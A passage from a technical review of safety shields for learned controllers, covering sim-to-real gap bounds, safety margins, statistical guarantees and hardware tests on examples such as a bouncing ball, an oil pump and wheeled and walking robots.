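$$f_{\text{plant}} - f = (f_{\text{plant}} - \hat{f}) + (\hat{f} - f),$$

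and $\gamma$ bounds only the second. Sangeerth and colleagues state openly that they assume the detailed simulator to be close to reality. For a shield that someone computed from a physics engine in the first place, the method adds nothing about the plant, because such a shield starts from $\hat{f}$ and inherits the unmeasured part in full.

Even the transfer from one program to another sometimes failed. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the earlier Turtlebot controller 1,000 times in Gazebo from the same starting state, and the robot collided in 44 runs. The 2024 theorem assumes that the detailed system always moves to the same next state from a given state and input, but Gazebo's simulated sensors and motors are noisy.

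The 2026 method replaces the successor with its average, written $\mathbb{E}$:

$$|\mathbb{E}\hat{f}_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u).$$

The true average is unknown, so the program repeats each run $n$ times (1,000 in the Turtlebot experiment) and uses the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this mean differs from the true average by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2 n)$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the variance. A similar term covers the states between the samples. With the new function, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the reported guarantee was 95.95%.

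The guarantee concerns the average path, as Sangeerth and colleagues point out, but a shield has to keep every run safe. If a real ball's rebound factor varies between 0.80 and 1.00 and the model's between 0.85 and 0.95, with both averaging 0.90, the gap between the averages is zero. Yet the real ball can lose more energy in one bounce than the model allows.

The 95.95% figure also needs checking. With the printed variance limit of 0.007 and tolerance of 0.01, the inequality gives error probabilities of 0.07 and 0.14 for each position coordinate, not the 0.0028 and 0.0056 in the paper, and the overall guarantee falls to about 57%. A tolerance of 0.05 would reproduce the paper's values, so this may be a misprint. A second problem is that the proof applies the inequality to one state and input at a time, while the claim requires the estimates for all states and inputs to be accurate at once.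 The 1,000 clean runs are still evidence about Gazebo. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on a real machine to future work.

### Data needed and size of the bounds

| | Data in the experiments | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance (Liu and colleagues; Tang and Althoff) | 33 minutes of arm movement; 10 or 11 contact runs of 2 seconds | The recorded tests; anything else is interpolation or extrapolation |
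| Scenario bound (Akella and colleagues) | 600 and 100 random samples | All but a small share of the states and actions drawn from $\pi$ |
| Gap function (Sangeerth and colleagues) | A dense grid of simulator runs | The whole region, if the Lipschitz constants are right |

The gap function offers the most but would take by far the most work to measure on a plant. Covering the pendulum's small region at $\varepsilon = 0.0022$ takes at least 26,000 starting states. Testing 25 torques from each state requires about 650,000 runs. If an engineer needed ten seconds to bring a real pendulum into the starting state for each run, the measurements would take two and a half months without a break.

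For the Turtlebot, fully covering the stated region would take at least 100 billion runs, too many for the reported 7.3 hours. Sangeerth and colleagues probably varied only the robot's direction, because its position on an empty floor does not affect how it moves. Such symmetries can also greatly reduce the data needed from a plant, but each one is an assumption that may be false, as this one would be on a sloping floor.

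The measured bounds on the gap can be larger than the robot's own movement in one time step. The model of the wheeled Robotarium robot changes its state by at most about 0.10 per step, with metres and radians combined, while the bound is 0.198. The Turtlebot drives at most 1 cm in a step of 0.01 seconds, but its gap function allows an error of about 6 cm in the 2024 paper and 11 cm in the 2026 one. In a safety game with this margin, the adversary could push the robot towards an obstacle faster than the robot could drive away, so no state would be safe. The published controllers seem unlikely to withstand the full bound at that time step.

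This is partly because sensor noise and the terms added for unsampled states do not shrink with the time step. Measuring over the shield's whole control period, with a separate bound for each variable, should give more useful numbers.

### States near failure

Errors in a shield matter most near the edge of the winning region, where ordinary operation produces little data. Suppose the cells near the edge make up 1% of the states drawn from $\pi$, so that about six of 600 samples fall in these cells. A guarantee that covers 99.5% of all draws allows the other 0.5% to lie entirely near the edge, so the gap could exceed the bound in half of the draws there. For a controller that spends 10% of its time near the edge, the gap might then exceed the bound in 5% of its steps.

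Sampling from a distribution concentrated on the strip and computing a separate bound for it solves the statistical problem. With 600 samples from the strip alone, the 99.5% guarantee applies to the strip. Whether anyone can collect those samples depends on what makes the states there dangerous.

In some tasks, a dangerous state differs from a safe one only in the surroundings. A wheeled robot moves in much the same way 10 cm from a wall as in the middle of an empty floor, so an engineer can measure the gap between the simulator and the real robot on the empty floor and use the result near the wall. This makes a navigation task comparatively easy to cover with measurements.

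In other cases, the dynamics themselves change under dangerous conditions. A car near the limit of its grip starts to slide, and the robot that hit the board too hard tilted its own mounting. Measurements from gentler operation do not capture these effects, and collecting measurements that do puts the machine at risk. Liu and colleagues warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

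Tang and Althoff suggest testing a risky case a few times and relying on normal runs for the rest of the uncertainty. Their single fast run was enough for the widened model to enclose the other runs at that speed and at 0.225 m/s. But they had to know beforehand which case to test, and it is hard to judge from one run how much such runs vary. Approaching the limit in small steps is safer. An engineer could test at 0.21 m/s and go on to 0.22 m/s only if the measurements still fit the model. A measurement outside the model at 0.21 m/s would warn the engineer before the faster test, though an effect that sets in suddenly may give no warning.

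Above the highest speed anyone is willing to test, the bound is an extrapolation. The engineer can use it with a wider margin, or treat the untested states as unsafe when computing the shield. The second option reduces performance somewhat but removes the need for data from those states.

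## Building the gap into the shield as a margin

If an engineer has a bound on the gap between the simulator and the real system, they can compute a shield that treats every state within that bound of a simulated successor as a possible successor too. These extra successors are the *margin*. They give the adversary in the safety game more moves, so the new shield permits fewer actions than the old one, but its guarantee also holds on the real system.

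### The one-step argument

Let $R_a(s)$ be the set of states that the simulator can return for state $s$ and action $a$. Suppose measurements and numerical checks support a bound $\varepsilon$: whatever state $s'$ the plant reaches from $s$ under $a$, some state $r$ in $R_a(s)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. The enlarged game then has these arrows:

$$C \xrightarrow{a}_{\varepsilon} C' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \|s'-r\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } s \in C,\ r \in R_a(s),\ s' \in C'.$$

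The program solves this game with the same loop as before and obtains a smaller winning region $W_\varepsilon$. If the plant starts in $W_\varepsilon$ and the controller obeys the new shield, the plant stays there for ever:

1. At some decision, the plant is in a state $s$ whose cell belongs to $W_\varepsilon$. The controller takes a permitted action $a$.
2. The plant moves to $s'$. By the bound, some simulated successor $r$ in $R_a(s)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $s'$.
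3. The enlarged game therefore has an arrow from the cell of $s$ to the cell of $s'$.
4. The shield permits $a$ only if every such arrow leads into $W_\varepsilon$, so the cell of $s'$ belongs to $W_\varepsilon$. That cell is safe and has a permitted action, and the argument starts again from $s'$.

The proof is the same as for Theorem 1, but with more transitions. It uses the bound only inside $W_\varepsilon$ and only for permitted actions, so an engineer doesn't have to measure the gap for a ball that has almost stopped bouncing. The engineer can compute $W_\varepsilon$ with a provisional $\varepsilon$ and then check that the bound holds there.

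Only the last step of the sampling algorithm changes. The program adds every cell within $\varepsilon$ of a run's final state, instead of just the cell that contains that state. With a velocity margin of 0.2 m/s and cells 0.02 m/s wide, it adds about 21 cells instead of one.

The second solution is necessary because cutting a strip off the edge of the old winning region can leave cells that depend on actions leading into the strip. In the idealised ball game, a rebound factor of 0.83 instead of 0.85 lowers the next peak by 0.21 to 0.25 m near the limit. Cutting 0.25 m off the model's region would raise the lowest permitted peak from 4.30 to 4.55 m, but the player needs 5.04 m to keep the real ball in play.

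### Why the errors do not add up

The bound $\varepsilon$ applies to a single control period, but the guarantee has no time limit because the shield checks the plant's actual state before every decision. Each prediction starts from that state, so errors from earlier predictions don't carry over.

Comparing whole trajectories is much harder. Suppose a simulator starts in the same state as the plant and then runs alongside it without correction. If the distance between two states can grow by a factor of at most $L$ in one period, the error after $T$ periods can reach

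$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

Even with $L = 1$, this bound is $T\varepsilon$. A velocity error of 0.02 m/s per decision could grow to 24 m/s over the 1,200 decisions of a two-minute run, which is faster than the ball ever moves. By then, the simulated ball may be rising while the real one falls. A simulator can therefore be too inaccurate to predict the ball's position that far ahead and still be accurate enough for a shield.

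The argument requires the controller to know the state. If the sensor can be wrong by up to $\eta$, the engineer can measure the gap using sensor readings instead of true states. The proof then shows that the readings stay inside $W_\varepsilon$, but the true state may be up to $\eta$ away from the reading. The game therefore has to start from a smaller safe set that contains only cells at least $\eta$ away from every unsafe state.

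### A separate allowance for missed samples

The proof also needs the game to include every successor that the simulator can return, but a sampled game includes only those that came up in a run. If no state in a cell is farther than $d$ from a starting point, every simulated successor lies within $Ld$ of a sampled one. The plant's successor may lie another $\varepsilon$ from the simulated one in the same direction, so the margin has to be $\varepsilon + Ld$.

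The allowance is small in free flight. With four starting points per dimension, including the edges, every state in a cell of width 0.02 is within 0.0033 of a starting point in each variable. A difference in velocity adds a tenth of its size to the difference in height, so $L$ is 1.1 and the allowance is about 0.004, a fifth of the cell's width.

At a bounce, no useful $L$ exists, because two neighbouring states can end the period with velocities 19 m/s apart. Those cells need different treatment, such as splitting them at the moment of impact or using an enclosure from a reachability tool.

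### A bound that sometimes fails

Measurements often support only a bound that holds most of the time. Suppose that at each decision the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The probability that this happens at least once in $T$ decisions is then at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{the bound fails at least once}) \le T\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$ and 1,200 decisions, this gives 12%. The formula holds even if the failures are related, for instance because a cold ball rebounds weakly all day. If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 11.3%, only slightly below the simpler sum.

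When the bound fails, the plant may still land in $W_\varepsilon$ by luck, so a failure does not always cause an accident. But the proof no longer applies once the plant leaves $W_\varepsilon$, so $T\delta$ is the figure to report.

The sum grows with every decision. At $\delta = 0.0001$, it reaches 100% after 10,000 decisions, which is less than 17 minutes of play. Keeping the risk at 1% for a year of continuous play would require a $\delta$ of about 3 in 100 billion. Confirming a $\delta$ that small by random testing would take roughly 95 billion samples without a failure, or 300 years of recording at a tenth of a second per sample. A guarantee for long operation therefore needs either a bound justified on physical grounds or a known shape for the tail of the error distribution.

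Uncertainty from a single measurement of $\varepsilon$ does not grow in this way. If an engineer measures $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, the 5% chance that the measurement was misleading counts only once, however long the machine runs.

### What a margin costs the bouncing ball

Lowering the rebound factor from 0.85 to 0.83 reduces the speed after a 10 m/s impact by 0.2 m/s, or ten cells of width 0.02 m/s. An engineer could cover this difference by allowing for a velocity error of 0.2 m/s at every decision, or by extending the rebound factor's range down to 0.83.

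The idealised game from the previous calculations shows what each choice costs. Let $v$ be the speed at which the ball rises through 4 m, where the player gives it the weakest hit. Under the uniform margin, the adversary can slow the ball by 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second, whichever way it is moving. This acts like a drag of $D = 2$ m/s². The ball falls with an acceleration of $9.81 - D$ and slows on the way up at $9.81 + D$, so its speed when it next rises through 4 m satisfies

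$$v'^2 = \beta^2\big[(0.9v+4)^2 + 8(9.81-D)\big] - 8(9.81+D),$$

where $\beta$ is the rebound factor. If $v'^2 - v^2$ is negative for every $v$, the ball loses energy in every cycle and the player eventually loses it. The table gives the largest value that this difference can take, for a player who hits at exactly 4 m and for one who hits a full control period later.

| Allowance | Hit at exactly 4 m (m²/s²) | Hit 0.1 s later (m²/s²) |
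|---|---|---|
| None, lowest factor 0.85 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Range widened to 0.83 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| 0.2 m/s at every decision | −21.5 | −29.0 |

The uniform margin leaves the winning region empty. After at most ten hits, even a ball that rises through 4 m at 14 m/s, the highest speed in the published state space, no longer reaches 4 m. The formula is slightly inaccurate because it spreads the adversary's changes evenly over time, but the deficit is far too large for this to change the result.

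With the widened range, a winning region remains only if the player's timing is nearly perfect. With a factor of 0.83, the weakest hit cannot replace the lost energy above about 4.09 m. The ball rises about half a metre between decisions, so a real player's first chance to hit it may come at any height from 4 to 4.5 m. A shield computed for 0.83 and a control period of 0.1 s may therefore have an empty winning region too, and only solving that game would settle the question. If the hit always comes a full period late, the player needs a factor of at least about 0.841.

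The structured margin is still much less conservative. A cycle from one hit to the next lasts about 0.8 s, or eight decisions. A weak rebound happens once per cycle and slows the ball by about 0.26 m/s at its usual impact speed of 13 m/s. The uniform margin lets the adversary slow the ball by 0.2 m/s at each decision, or 1.6 m/s per cycle, although nothing in free flight could slow it that much.

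For the perfectly timed player, the largest uniform margin that leaves any winning region is about 0.044 m/s, little more than two cells. The rebound factor can fall to 0.828, which causes an error of 0.22 m/s after an impact at 10 m/s, five times that margin. The grid leaves even less room for a margin, because the adversary may place the ball anywhere in its cell at every decision. This may be one reason why Brorholt and colleagues found no safe strategy with the reachability tool JuliaReach on cells of width 0.02.

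The program widens a parameter's range by sampling it at several values and recording the successors for all of them. The transfer proof still works, since it requires only an arrow for every move the plant can make. A user who cannot change the parameters of a black-box simulator can get much of the same benefit by letting $\varepsilon$ depend on the state. For the ball, the margin would be about 0.3 m/s in cells from which it can touch the ground within the period, and close to zero elsewhere.

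A range of rebound factors does not allow for a hit that lands late, whereas a uniform margin covers any cause whose effect stays within $\varepsilon$. The natural compromise is to use a range for each known parameter and a small uniform margin for everything else. In the ball example, there is very little room for both. A player with perfect timing can tolerate a uniform margin of at most 0.044 m/s with a rebound factor of 0.85, 0.024 m/s with 0.84, and 0.004 m/s with 0.83.

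### The HYDAC oil pump

An industrial case shows that explicit margins can be practical. In *Timed Controller Synthesis*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues computed a controller for an oil pump from HYDAC Electronic. Brorholt and colleagues later computed a shield for what appears to be the same pump, with the same 20-second consumption cycle and two-second wait between switches. The pump delivers 2.2 litres a second, and the machine sometimes draws oil faster than that. The tank must always hold between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, preferably near the lower limit because high pressure wastes energy and wears out the equipment.

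The machine's consumption can differ from its nominal rate by 0.1 litres a second. The computed controller measures the volume once per cycle, then follows a fixed list of switching times. The machine draws oil for ten seconds of each cycle, so by the end of the cycle the volume may be up to a litre higher or lower than predicted. These errors add up only until the next measurement, so the "one step" of the transfer proof is here the whole cycle.

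Cassez and colleagues built the remaining uncertainty into the control objective. They looked for an interval of starting volumes, $V_1$ to $V_2$, from which the controller can keep the volume between 5 and 25 litres and end the cycle between $V_1 + m$ and $V_2 - m$, whatever the fluctuations. The margin $m$ covers imprecise measurements and timing. Because each cycle ends inside the interval where it began, the controller can repeat the procedure indefinitely.

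A larger margin requires a wider interval and therefore more oil in the tank. The table shows the increase for two time resolutions of the game.

| Margin $m$ (litres) | Interval, 1 s steps (litres) | Worst mean volume | Interval, 0.5 s steps (litres) | Worst mean volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1–9.4 | 8.20 | 5.1–8.3 | 7.95 |
| 0.2 | 5.1–9.6 | 8.25 | 5.1–8.5 | 7.95 |
| 0.3 | 5.1–9.8 | 8.35 | 5.1–8.7 | 7.95 |
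| 0.4 | 5.1–10.0 | 8.45 | 5.1–8.9 | 8.05 |

Quadrupling the margin raised the worst mean volume by only 1% to 3%. Halving the time step, which makes the model finer, lowered it by more than that.

The game was a simplification with discrete time, so besides adding the margin, the researchers used the tool PHAVer to check the controller for $m = 0.4$ and half-second steps in a continuous model. This model included the fluctuating consumption, errors of 0.01 seconds in the switching times and errors of 0.06 litres in the measured volume. When the volume started anywhere in the interval, widened by the measurement error, it stayed within its limits and returned to the interval at the end of the cycle.

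HYDAC's engineers had designed their own controller with the help of simulations. Its 400 lines of code were too complex for PHAVer, so Cassez and colleagues checked a simplified version that repeats the switching times the controller settles into without noise. This version can violate the volume limits after four cycles because it never measures the volume, so each cycle can add as much as another litre of error. The violation does not prove that the full controller fails, because that controller adjusts its switching times after every cycle. But simulations of ten cycles had revealed no problem, probably because random fluctuations tend to cancel out, unlike those chosen by an adversary.

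The robust controllers also performed better in simulation, with a mean volume between 7.4 and 7.7 litres, compared with 11.2 for HYDAC's controller and 13.5 for a simple one that switches at a low and a high mark. A margin makes a given method more cautious, but a controller without one may waste more through poor planning.

In the 2023 shield paper, Brorholt and colleagues add a random perturbation to the pump's consumption pattern because the exact consumption is unknown. Since the volume has both an upper and a lower limit, the samples must include both ends of the perturbation's range. The paper describes no allowance for errors in the measured volume or in the switching times. If the finest published grid measures volume in litres, the sensor error of 0.06 litres would be more than half a cell. But a shield that reads the volume at every decision needs a much smaller allowance for consumption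 than a controller that reads it every 20 seconds.

### Ranges for unknown probabilities

In the HYDAC case, the engineers knew how large each error could be. Three recent methods instead derive the margin from data.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers systems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. The program uses repeated samples of each state and action to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of every transition. An adversary may choose any probabilities within these intervals.

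The shield limits the probability of a violation by keeping a *violation budget*, the risk that the controller may still take. Suppose the budget is 2% and an action may lead to a state from which the risk of a violation is 5%. If the chance of reaching that state, estimated from the samples, is 30%, the expected risk is 1.5%, and a shield that uses this estimate permits the action. If the interval around the estimate runs from 20% to 50%, the worst-case risk is 2.5%, and the robust shield permits the action only in a random mixture with a safer one.

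Their theorems state that every controller under this shield meets the safety requirement for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every such controller also meets the requirement on the real system. The program sets the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true probabilities. The remaining 5% risk that at least one interval is wrong is taken once and does not grow with the length of the run.

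Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one computed from the observed frequencies alone. They used six simulated tasks, including two versions of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The frequency-based shield often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shield met it whenever the program could compute one. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed, and the controller performed nearly as well as it would with a fully known system only as the data grew. Each safety estimate comes from 15 episodes for each of three training runs, so the experiments can expose a bad shield but provide little evidence about rare failures.

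Here, missed successors are transitions that never occurred in the samples. No number of samples can show that such a transition is impossible. In one task, with 2,222 safety-relevant states and two actions, the interval for an unseen transition still reaches about 0.1% after 20,000 samples of a state-action pair. The method therefore assumes either that someone knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability.

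The guarantee covers only the simulators, because all the samples came from them. Extending it to a real system would require samples from that system. For the task with 2,222 states, taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would mean recording about 89 million steps.

### Bounds that tighten while the machine runs

The method in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* starts with a wide structured margin and narrows it during operation. An expert writes the shield as a formula containing bounds on the unknown parameters and proves once, with computer assistance, that the formula is safe for every value within the bounds.

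In the train example, with its acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, the strongest braking command is $-B$, so the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$, where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\overline{\varphi}$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. At speed $v$ it can then stop within

$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi})}.$$

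The shield permits a command only if the train could still stop in time afterwards, even with the worst parameters. With $B = 1$ m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the shield has to reserve 286 m for stopping if $\theta$ is at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ is at most 0.1. If measurements raise the lower bound on $\theta$ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on $\varphi$ to 0.02, 215 m is enough.

Each new bound comes from noisy measurements and has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a *safety budget*, for example one in a million, and stops updating the bounds when the budget runs out. By the main theorem, the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, however long it lasts. The risk grows with the number of updates rather than the number of decisions, as in the $T\delta$ formula.

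Averaging measurements reduces the allowance for noise that each update needs. Suppose each measurement of the acceleration has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and an update is allowed to be wrong once in 100 million cases. A bound from one measurement needs an allowance of 0.56 m/s², but a bound from the average of 100 measurements needs only 0.056 m/s². The program must select the measurements without using their values, because it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones, and it must not reuse a measurement for a later decision.

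The theorem requires the formula to describe the plant for some value of the unknowns, and the noise to have the assumed distribution. More measurements cannot make up for a formula that leaves out, for example, a delay in braking.

### Gaussian-process recovery shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics from data with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that returns both a predicted next state and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger where there is little data, so the margin varies from state to state without anyone having to specify where the errors are.

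The method assumes a simple backup controller and a small backup region in which this controller can keep the system forever. It does not compute a winning region in advance. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the learner took that action and the backup controller then took over. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. The shield permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

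Unlike a precomputed shield with a one-step margin, this shield predicts many steps without a new measurement, so uncertainty accumulates over the prediction. It also approximates every prediction by a normal distribution. This would fit poorly for a ball that may or may not have bounced by the end of a period, because the possible states form two separate groups.

The safety theorem adds up the failure probabilities of the individual decisions, as in the $T\delta$ formula. For the hopping robot in the experiments, Goodall allowed a failure probability of 0.0001 per decision over 1,000 decisions, which guarantees safety with a probability of at least 90%. A table caption gives 0.00001 instead, but the guarantees in the table match 0.0001.

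The sum of the permitted failure probabilities can also stay finite over unlimited time if the probability shrinks with each decision $t$, for example in proportion to $1/(t+1)^2$. For normally distributed errors, this increases the margin only moderately. Limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,200 decisions takes a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations at every step. With the shrinking sequence that Goodall suggests, the margin at the 1,200th decision is about 6 standard deviations, and the guarantee continues beyond it. But this relies on knowing how rare very large errors are, and a few hundred measurements on a plant cannot establish that.

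At the end of training, the shield had a measured safety probability of 100% in all ten simulated tasks. In seven of them, it also achieved or tied for the highest reward among the methods that were always safe. Some violations occurred early in training because the learned model was not yet accurate. The guarantee assumes a well-calibrated model, so it does not cover the period when the system is still collecting the data to build one. On a real machine, that data would have to come from somewhere safer, such as the backup region.

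The hopping robot's shield overruled the learner at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright without ever following its learned behaviour. A safe result can therefore hide how much the shield restricts the learner, so a safety figure for a shield with a margin should be reported with how often the shield let the learner act.

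## Testing the shielded system on the plant

A margin protects the plant only if the bound on the gap is correct, and no bound covers an effect that nobody measured. Running the shielded controller on the plant tests the whole system, including the sensors, table lookup, computer delays and actuators. A single violation refutes the claim that the shield keeps the plant safe, provided the run started inside the winning region and the controller took only permitted actions. Runs without violations support the claim only up to the zero-failure bound, and only for the controllers, starting states and machine condition tested.

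### Designing the test

A test can miss a fault in a shield if the driver, which picks among the permitted actions, never takes an action that the shield wrongly permits. This can happen in the idealised ball game when the shield is computed for a rebound factor of 0.85, but the real ball's factor is 0.83 and every hit is as weak as the game allows. A player who hits the ball at release and again each time it rises through 4 m keeps it in play from any release height between 7 and 10 m, and so never exposes the fault. A player who hits only when the shield forbids waiting loses the ball from all of these heights. After a release at 9 m, for example, the ball returns to 6.20 m, the shield permits another bounce without a hit, and the ball then reaches only 4.27 m, which is too low for the player to save it.

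A random player rarely tests the permission to wait. A ball that peaks at 6 m takes about 0.64 s to rise there from 4 m. The player makes six decisions in that time and has a 1 in 64 chance of waiting at all of them. An adversarial driver is a better test. At each decision, it can take the permitted action whose recorded successors come closest to the edge of the winning region. This requires the shield's table but no training.

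Such a driver also brings the plant to the dangerous states, so the engineer doesn't have to set them up by hand. But the driver may break the machine if the shield is wrong, so it makes sense to begin with a cautious driver and to install an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the shield.

If different controllers will use the same shield, the test should include several of them. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) does this for a safety filter on a four-legged robot. In simulation, it tests the filter with pairings of three route planners and three walking controllers, and with a single network that does both jobs.

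An adversarial test searches for failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in normal use. Measuring that rate requires random starting states from a stated distribution, the controller that will actually run, and a number of runs fixed in advance. An engineer who stops as soon as the record looks good, or who discards a failed run as a setup mistake, can no longer use the zero-failure formula. Runs on one afternoon share the same temperature and wear. Fifty runs without a failure on a warm ball are weak evidence about a cold one, so the engineer should spread the runs over several days and, if possible, several machines.

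The definition of a violation matters too. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) counted a run as unsafe if the centre of a self-driving car came within 2.5 m of the centre of a pedestrian dummy. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 m away. In one run the car hit the dummy when their centres were 2.06 m apart, and in another it came within 1.58 m without touching it. A single distance threshold therefore can't separate collisions from harmless passes.

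For a shield with a precomputed table, the test should also record each time the plant enters a cell outside the winning region. According to the proof, this never happens, so one such event refutes the guarantee even if the plant recovers. These events are at least as common as accidents, which makes them easier to detect in a short test.

### A wheeled robot with and without its shield

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields for the ball, the converter and the pump in simulation. The hardware studies below use other kinds of shields, none of which uses a table from a sampled safety game.

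*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) compares the same robot with and without a shield. The robot drives to one of three marked places in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 m. A language model interprets the instruction, and a small neural network chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward, based partly on eleven distance readings from a laser scanner.

The shield enforces five hand-written rules, one of which forbids driving forward when the readings straight ahead are below 0.2 m. Before deployment, a verification program certified that the small network's actions satisfy all five rules without the shield on 77.1% of the input space, so at run time the shield checks the network's actions only in the remaining 22.9%.

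In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. That would be 5 of 18 episodes, but Corsi and colleagues don't state how many unshielded episodes they ran.

If both groups had 18 episodes and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group with a probability of only about 2.3%. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the shield helps. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the shielded robot is. For 18 clean episodes and a 5% chance of error, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit on the collision rate of

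$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.153.$$

At 95% confidence, the shielded robot could still collide in up to about 15% of episodes. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 episodes without a collision, or about ten hours of driving at two minutes per episode.

Corsi and colleagues write that "the safety guarantees are preserved by the verified shield" as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. This is largely right for what they verified, which is the network's outputs for given sensor readings, because moving the network to a real robot does not change those outputs. But the verification does not model how the robot moves or what the scanner detects, so it can't show that obeying the rules prevents collisions.

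When the scanner gets no valid return in some direction, the program enters the maximum distance of 3 m for that direction. A surface that reflects too little light, such as glass or dark plastic, may then look like free space, and the shield lets the robot drive forward. This can happen even if the scanner is correctly calibrated and the input is within the verified range. Entering zero instead would be more cautious, but it would stop the robot whenever a return is missing.

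The printed rule for driving forward puts a limit on all three forward readings together. If the program applies it that way, a chair leg that shortens only the middle reading doesn't trigger the rule.

The certificate itself also allows for errors. For the real robot, Corsi and colleagues set the verification so that, with 97.6% confidence, the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume, where the shield doesn't intervene. Their theorem multiplies this share by how strongly the robot's visits concentrate in part of the input space. If the robot spends all its time evenly spread over a tenth of that space, the bound is

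$$0.005 \times 10 \times 0.771 \approx 3.9\%$$

of steps in which the robot may break a rule. The real figure is probably far lower, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

One trial supports the decision to give the shield its own sensor. The system that tracks the robot's position failed, but the robot continued to avoid obstacles because the shield uses only the laser readings.

### A walking robot that predicts its own footsteps

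*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator while a four-legged robot is walking instead of beforehand. A planner proposes the robot's next five footsteps, and the physics engine MuJoCo predicts the outcome. If MuJoCo predicts a collision, a search program tries hundreds of alternative footsteps and sends the best plan to the walking controller.

Shirwatkar and colleagues report that "all hardware runs completed successfully" on the real robot, but they do not give the number of runs or a count of contacts with obstacles. Completing a run is a weaker standard than avoiding contact. In their simulated tests, the robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps on average even with the filter. They state that the method has no theoretical safety guarantee.

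These remaining contacts can't come from a difference between simulator and plant, because the filter predicts with the same physics engine that simulates the robot. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of them to the leg's path between footsteps and to extra steps that the walking controller takes. Computing time also contributes. In one version of the search, going from three to six rounds reduced the predicted violations from 9.1 to 6.5 but raised the actual ones from 28.6 to 45.8. Each plan took 0.64 s to compute instead of 0.26 s, so it was out of date by the time the robot used it. A table lookup avoids most of this delay, but its output still depends on how old the measured state is, and a test on the plant includes that effect too.

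### A bound for rooms the robot has never seen

A robot that has operated safely in one room may not be safe in another. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) address this problem for a robot that navigates indoors by camera. They train two neural networks to control it, one that heads for the goal and one that only avoids obstacles. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle. When this estimate crosses a threshold, the second controller takes over. The entire shield is learned, without using a grid or solving a game.

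After a first round of training in simulation, the robot trains further in a stage called Lab, which is meant to resemble its final surroundings. The result is a probability distribution $P$ over controllers, which started out as $P_0$ before the Lab stage. From the average success rate $\hat{R}$ in $N$ Lab rooms, a theorem from learning theory gives a lower bound on the expected success rate $R$ in new rooms. In its basic form, it is

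$$R \ \ge\ \hat{R} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far the distribution moved during Lab training, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound is wrong because the Lab rooms happened to be unrepresentative. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* sets $\delta$ to 0.01. With 1,000 rooms, the bound lies 6.6 percentage points below the measured success rate even if the distribution did not move.

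The published bounds on the success rate are between 70% and 90%. A rate near 70% would be far too low for a robot in a house with children, which is one of the paper's examples of a place that requires a certificate. The bound is also an average over rooms, so a robot could meet it and still fail every time in one kind of room.

More importantly, the theorem covers only new rooms from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Hsu and colleagues assume that the real rooms come from this distribution, but the Lab stage for their hardware tests was a simulator with realistic furniture layouts. The theorem therefore applies to the controller's performance in unfamiliar simulated rooms. It does not account for differences between simulated and real images and movements.

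The hardware test can partly check this assumption. Hsu and colleagues ran the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. Thirty independent runs could at best show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%. If the outcome depends mostly on the space, the test gives closer to ten independent results than thirty, and with ten the limit rises to 26%.

For a sampled grid shield, the converter might be the most practical plant to test first. An electronic circuit can go through thousands of decisions a second, so a bench test could collect more data in an hour than a walking robot does in a year, and a failure would at worst destroy a few components.

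### How well simulated verdicts predict real ones

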